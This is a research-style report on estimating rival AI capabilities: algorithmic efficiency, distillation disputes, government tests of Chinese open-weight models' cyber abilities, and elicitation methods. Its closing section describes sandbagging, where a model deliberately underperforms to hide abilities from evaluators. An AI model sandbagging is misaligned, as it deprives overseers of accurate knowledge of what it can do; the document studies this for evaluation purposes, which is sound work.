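A better training method lets a developer reach the same score with less compute. Researchers measure the rate of improvement as the factor by which the required compute falls each year, and they disagree about how large that factor is.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the best-known estimate, from a 2024 study of 231 language models, with later work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, then compares those scores with training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any developer had needed to reach each of several capability levels. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and ends with its author's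 best guess.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times (forecast for the next year) |

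The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. A developer that is catching up can copy published methods and train on other models' outputs, so its costs may fall faster than the leader's. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

Ho and colleagues also had little data for separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They needed to know how much capability rises with compute alone, and could estimate this from only three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave yearly rates of progress of 4, 5 and 20 times. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

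Another objection is that the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the run. The 2024 study implied that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the individual improvements on small models and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

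Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and they corrected the balance between parameters and data after 2022. These changes make up 88% of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and they extrapolated to 10^23, so the evidence is only suggestive. If they are right, a small covert project would benefit less from new methods than a leading company would.

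An analyst's estimate of capability depends heavily on how fast training methods are assumed to improve. If they improve threefold each year, a run today is equivalent to a run two years ago that used nine times as much compute. If they improve tenfold, it is equivalent to one that used 100 times as much. These estimates differ by a factor of 11, whereas the high and low estimates from physical evidence for the site with 100,000 H100s differed by a factor of only about three.

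### Better data and post-training

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Developers once trained models largely on unfiltered web pages, but they now filter those pages heavily and add text that other models have written for training. Epoch AI thinks this may explain most of the measured gain in efficiency, but nobody has measured its share well. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of up to a threefold gain from better data selection and consider them highly uncertain.

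An analyst who knew the effect of each of a rival's improvements could not multiply them to find the combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from changes they had tested separately and got a 21.7-fold efficiency gain, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times more efficient.

Analysts can estimate the effect of post-training somewhat better. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. They then began to use reinforcement learning on a larger scale to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates in its article on GPT-5 that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the article's example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training would need $20 million of pretraining with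 the new techniques, instead of $200 million. The estimate comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

Post-training probably explains why OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If so, ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, a difference of about a year's progress at the frontier. By their average conversion rate, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to gain that much from size alone.

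Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If experiments are counted, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. An observer who measured the activity of OpenAI's data centres might therefore have expected progress that the final training run alone would not have suggested.

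### Distillation from a rival's model

Distillation lets a weaker model learn from a stronger one's solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. An estimate of the weaker model's training compute omits the compute used to train the stronger one, so the developer appears unusually efficient.

Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model and took 3% as much compute to train. Recent evidence is less clear, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill.

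Distillation also transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8% on mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence that a distilled model has caught up on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this uneven transfer could explain the uneven record of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

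In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment details and other records. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

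Distillation from Claude seems to have mattered much more to MiniMax than to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange with Claude. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have obtained a little over 1 billion, compared with the roughly 4 billion that others have used to distil R1. DeepSeek may have used other American models too. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers from DeepSeek's own model, which could have made each exchange more useful. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and it published a summary of its evidence but not the records.

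US officials made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would last as American companies improved their defences. By July, senior US officials were threatening investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

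On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

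China rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

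American companies have responded by using software to look for suspicious patterns of use and by checking new accounts more strictly. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities. Records from these efforts give a government some evidence about a rival's training data that satellites cannot provide.

### The DeepSeek-R1 episode

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On some benchmarks it matched o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many people had expected export controls to keep Chinese developers further behind.

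Much of the surprise concerned a reported training cost of less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.58 million. The report stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, chip purchases and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek put the cost of that training at $294,000.

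The figure was plausible for what it covered. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H800 is about as fast as an H100, so at full speed the chips could have performed 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the stated time, which implies a utilisation of about 33%. Both calculations use DeepSeek's own numbers, so they show only that its account is internally consistent.

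DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. The estimated total included about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and many slower H20s. DeepSeek did not confirm the estimate, but if it is right, V3's training run used about 4% of those chips.

One interpretation of the episode is that training compute was a misleading guide for analysts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used 4 × 10^25 for o1. General progress in methods would explain only part of this tenfold difference. V3 appeared about seven months after GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI probably based o1. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of three to ten each year, they would have reduced DeepSeek's by a factor of two to four in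 that time. Distillation might explain some of the rest. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. Epoch's guess for o1's compute could also be too high, or R1 could have been weaker than o1 in ways the benchmarks did not measure.

The other interpretation is that analysts counted the wrong thing, because they compared the cost of DeepSeek's final pretraining run with American companies' entire budgets. Counting DeepSeek's chips would have given a better warning. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, the 20,000 faster chips alone could have performed 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 15 times what R1 required and more than the guess for o1.

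The second interpretation better explains the shock at R1's price, but it does not explain how DeepSeek got such good results from so little training compute. The first interpretation is at least partly right about that. An analyst with an accurate chip count would have known that DeepSeek could train a model as large as o1, but one who had correctly measured R1's training run would probably have underestimated the model.

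### What training compute still supports

Training compute can still give a rough ranking of models if the differences in compute are large enough. The spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies gives a rough idea of how large. If two models come from the same developer and period, and their other differences follow a bell curve, the model with three times as much training compute has about a 70% chance of scoring higher. The chance is 87% with ten times as much compute and 99% with 100 times. These odds would be worse for models from different developers.

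A model can be more capable than another overall and still be worse at some skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on its overall index in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was well ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering.

Compute estimates are more useful for setting a limit on what a rival has probably achieved. Epoch AI considered whether a company with a tenth of the compute of its competitors could catch up by inventing better methods, copying them or distilling stronger models. It concluded that distillation would narrow the gap several-fold but that the company probably could not close it. Leading companies also have talented researchers and can copy their rivals. Consistent with this, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier since 2023 by an average of seven months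 on Epoch AI's index, and never by less than four.

Chinese developers also act as if compute limits them. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects that to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A limit of this kind needs a generous margin for better methods. Reasoning techniques gave roughly a tenfold gain within a few months, and a rival could keep a similar discovery secret. The margin should be even wider for a narrow skill. On a test of difficult mathematics, Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold difference in compute efficiency between a developer's more and less efficient models, compared with a 41-fold difference on the general test.

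For the site with 100,000 H100s, the highest estimate for a single run was 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who allowed for the rival's methods being ten times as efficient would ask what domestic developers could achieve with 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If none of them had yet trained a model with that much compute, the analyst would have to extrapolate from models trained with less.

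## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

A government that has a copy of a rival's model can test it directly instead of inferring its abilities from training compute. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regularly test these models.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models described below on rented cloud servers instead of the companies' online services, so the developer could not see the questions or substitute a different version of the model. CAISI also repeated at least one test whose result the developer had published, to check that it had set the model up properly.

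### DeepSeek V4-Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks used private questions, which are useful because a model may have seen public ones, along with their answers, during training. One was a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

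| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
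| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On six of the nine, V4-Pro was within 7 percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the two private benchmarks and the hacking challenges, it was 33 to 39 points behind. (CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges.)

In DeepSeek's tests, on benchmarks it had selected, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI concluded that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

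### How CAISI combines the scores

CAISI reduces all these results to one number per model with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds:

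odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

For example, a model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 4 (80 ÷ 20). CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and gave each of the five fields equal weight.

GPT-5.5 received an ability score of 1,260 and V4-Pro received 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4-Pro's. On a task with a difficulty of 1,019, GPT-5.5 is 241 points above the difficulty and has odds of about 4, so it succeeds 80% of the time. V4-Pro's odds are 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.28, so it succeeds 22% of the time.

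Each ability estimate has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio could be between about 11 and 18.

The ratio applies to single tasks, and the difference will be smaller on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard ones. If both models always solve one third of the tasks, never solve another third, and solve the rest at rates of 80% and 22%, their overall scores are 60% and 41%, an odds ratio of about 2.2. An analyst who saw only these scores could easily underestimate the gap on the tasks that separate the models.

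Measuring a model's ability with a single score is also a simplification. V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind in hacking, so one score understates its mathematical ability and overstates its hacking ability. CAISI says it chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model available at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

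Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai published no results for hacking.

For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A government that obtained the weights of a secret model would not have such a prompt from the developer.

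British tests produced similar results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with older American models. It used 70 tasks that each require a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

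On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. Both did worse on the ranges. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it had only a few. The ranges also do not show whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep following a long plan.

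The comparison would look different if each model were tested on the same budget. An attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts would help only if the failures were partly due to chance.

### Objections to the choice of tests

Since V4-Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and far behind on three, CAISI's choice of benchmarks strongly affected the result. CAISI also belongs to a government competing with China, so a sceptic could suspect it of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly.

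CAISI's main safeguard was to commit to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests after seeing that V4-Pro did well on them. It also gave the models the same agent software and token budgets, and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. These measures do not show that the set of benchmarks was fair to begin with. Among the nine benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning. If each field had equal weight, it would count as much as the three mathematics tests together. The GLM-5.2 assessment had no test of abstract reasoning, so its overall result is not strictly comparable with V4-Pro's.

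Outsiders can't check whether the questions in a private test are fair. V4-Pro scored 74% on the public software benchmark and 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on public tests. But Opus 4.8 also fell, from 87% to 61%, so PortBench may be harder for some models than for others. All three models in the table scored above 90% on the public mathematics tests, which left little room for a stronger model to score higher.

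Evidence from outside government supports CAISI's general finding. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. An eight-month lag for V4-Pro is therefore unsurprising on a set of tests that includes private ones.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its online service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American agencies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model before the weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and covered only hacking. The agencies ran a limited selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

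One test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

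The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asks it to write an exploit, or code that takes advantage of the flaw, for each. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never wrote one, while the best American models averaged 20 out of 41. Models also earn credit for intermediate stages. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports overall scores of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

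UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The Last Ones had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-protected network. K3's overall hacking score was less certain than other models' scores because it came from ExploitBench alone.

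Each attempt on the range was limited to 100 million tokens, and some commenters objected that K3 uses unusually many and may have run out before reaching its best result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study in which raising the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million to 10 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking task it could manage from 3.1 hours to 10.5, measured by how long a human would take. UK AISI said its July tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to tune its setup for them.

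### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released a much stronger model, K3.1 Pro, three months later, on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If the two models share a pretrained base, an observer who had measured K3's pretraining perfectly would have learned nothing about the difference between them.

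The model's hacking ability improved along with its other abilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages but kept general coding tasks. The company said it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability.

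Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model had to write exploits for recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code, a short hint and three attempts. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved 33.3% and that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, had solved 85.7%.

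Removing the data cut K3.1 Pro's odds of success by a little more than half, from 9.5 to 4.3. But its predecessor, K3, had odds of only 0.5, so the released model's odds were still more than eight times as high. Maier considers the reduction more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests. Testing the published weights also shows only what that version can do. Moonshot had trained a version that was better at writing exploits, and a foreign government knows this only because the company disclosed it.

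The first detailed British results appeared in December, in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model from June 2026. The institute used three new ranges, and Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the figures:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network with basic protection, 23 steps | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 | Completed 2 of 10 attempts, average step 19 |
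| Harder version, starting outside the network | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | Completed 0 of 12 attempts | Completed 0 of 12 attempts |

There were too few attempts to rank the two models. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the results are good evidence that the models are in the same class, especially since their average progress was also similar.

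The July and December results are compatible because the tests compared the Chinese models with different American ones. K3 was far behind the best American models of the time when the agencies tested it in July. In December, UK AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched an American model that was six months old. On the hardest range, K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

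The ranges were also different, so step 17 of 32 in July cannot be compared with step 20 of 23 in December. The new networks had antivirus software on every machine and other protections that The Last Ones lacked, but still had no active defenders. Each attempt could use 200 million tokens, twice the earlier limit. K3.1 Pro's three successes on a better-protected network suggest that it is considerably more capable than K3, but some of the improvement could come from the higher token limit.

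UK AISI did not test exploit writing, so its results do not show how well Moonshot's removal of security data worked. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks.

### How far open-weight models lag

CAISI and UK AISI express their results as a lag, the number of months since a leading closed model (one whose weights are secret) had similar ability. Other groups also publish lags, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several for general ability and for hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

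| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
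| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| UK AISI, as reported by Faisal, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 4.5 months |

Some of the variation comes from timing. Epoch AI published its hacking estimate on 16 October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a week later. The lag shrinks when a strong open-weight model appears and grows again until the next one, so a single month's figure can be misleading.

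The choice of ability matters too. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53. Yet GPT-6 Astra models could break into the well-secured British network and K3.1 Pro could not. For a government worried about attacks on its computers, the general index would have given the wrong ranking. (Raschka also found that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so the lag of the best open-weight model does not apply to open-weight models in general.)

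The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in ability, because the frontier advances at varying speeds. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months, or 8 points on its index, and noted that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months apart, were also about 8 points apart. On hacking, UK AISI similarly notes that the lag in December was within July's range of four to seven months, but closed models had improved sharply in the spring and open-weight models had since reached that higher level.

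A model that lags by several months can still be capable of harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

All of these figures compare released models. They help predict when anyone will be able to download a model with a given ability, which is UK AISI's main reason for measuring the lag. They are less useful for comparing the two countries' most advanced work, because companies in both may have stronger unreleased models.

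## Abilities that tests fail to bring out

An evaluator with a copy of a model still has to test it on tasks, because its skills cannot be read from the weights. Whether the model succeeds depends on the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and any further training. Getting a model to show its full capability is called elicitation. The best score so far is only a lower bound on what the model could achieve on that test, because a different setup might always raise it.

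A model's test score can also overstate its practical usefulness. In a study by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, software maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, and would have rejected about half of it. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat this result as a fundamental limit on their abilities.

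### Better scaffolds

A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and controls when the model stops. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and the same models scored significantly higher, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

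Once the scaffold is reasonably good, further improvements seem to add little. In February 2026, METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company had tuned for its own models. METR measured the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. Neither commercial scaffold gave a significantly longer horizon. Claude Code did better for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of statistical resamples, or about half, and Codex did better for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Companies design these products for people who check the work as it proceeds, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering more help even though no user was present.

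A scaffold can also lower a model's score by wasting tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two Chinese models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, the wasteful scaffold would make the same model look much weaker.

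### Larger inference budgets

UK AISI has done much of the recent work on how much a larger token budget raises scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models far more tokens than tests usually allow. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and they summarised their earlier work when it became too long for the context window.

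| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

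The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. Evaluators already allow millions of tokens in software tests, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are unimportant. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. In medicine, extra tokens made almost no difference at any level.

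Letting models answer repeatedly raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it did not. This difference matters for hacking, because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked. The gain may be less useful in other fields, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was right, and a user without an answer key would not know which one to choose.

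Token limits have had a large effect on measurements of hacking ability. UK AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which the British and American agencies tested Kimi K3. In an earlier study of seven models on two cyber ranges, UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The improvement showed no sign of levelling off, and raising the budget required no technical skill from the person running the model.

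Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do, so a fixed limit also hides some of the progress between generations. Over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. UK AISI had kept the lower limit partly because models without it succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. A common limit, such as CAISI's equal token budgets, makes comparisons between models fairer but does not show the most that each model can do.

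Evaluators will often have to stop testing while a model's score is still rising, because finding its highest score takes so many tokens. UK AISI reports that on its hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling adds 5 points, for example, raising the success rate from 40% to 60% takes 16 times as many tokens.

### Further training

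Anyone with a model's weights can train it further. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, did this with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of mostly computer code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of its own product.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, tested by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
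|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (private) | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

Moonshot had already reached almost the same score on SWE-bench Multilingual by running the original model in its own test setup, so most of the apparent gain there may come from differences in testing. The 25-point gain on CursorBench is more informative. Cursor built that test from its engineers' real programming sessions, and the tasks have vaguer instructions and require much larger code changes than those in public tests. Cursor's training environment closely matched the test, which probably contributed to the gain, but a rival government would also train a model for the work it wanted done.

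It is often unclear whether training like this reveals an ability or creates one. Reinforcement learning sometimes only makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally. Cursor found that the chance of at least one success in several attempts rose along with the average, which suggests that its training also enabled the model to solve new problems. The distinction may not matter much to a government that wants to know what a rival could do with a model next month.

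### Experiments with hidden abilities

Evaluation is harder if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to hide an ability from inspectors, or a model could underperform without its developer's knowledge. Researchers study sandbagging by hiding an ability in a model themselves and seeing whether others can recover it.

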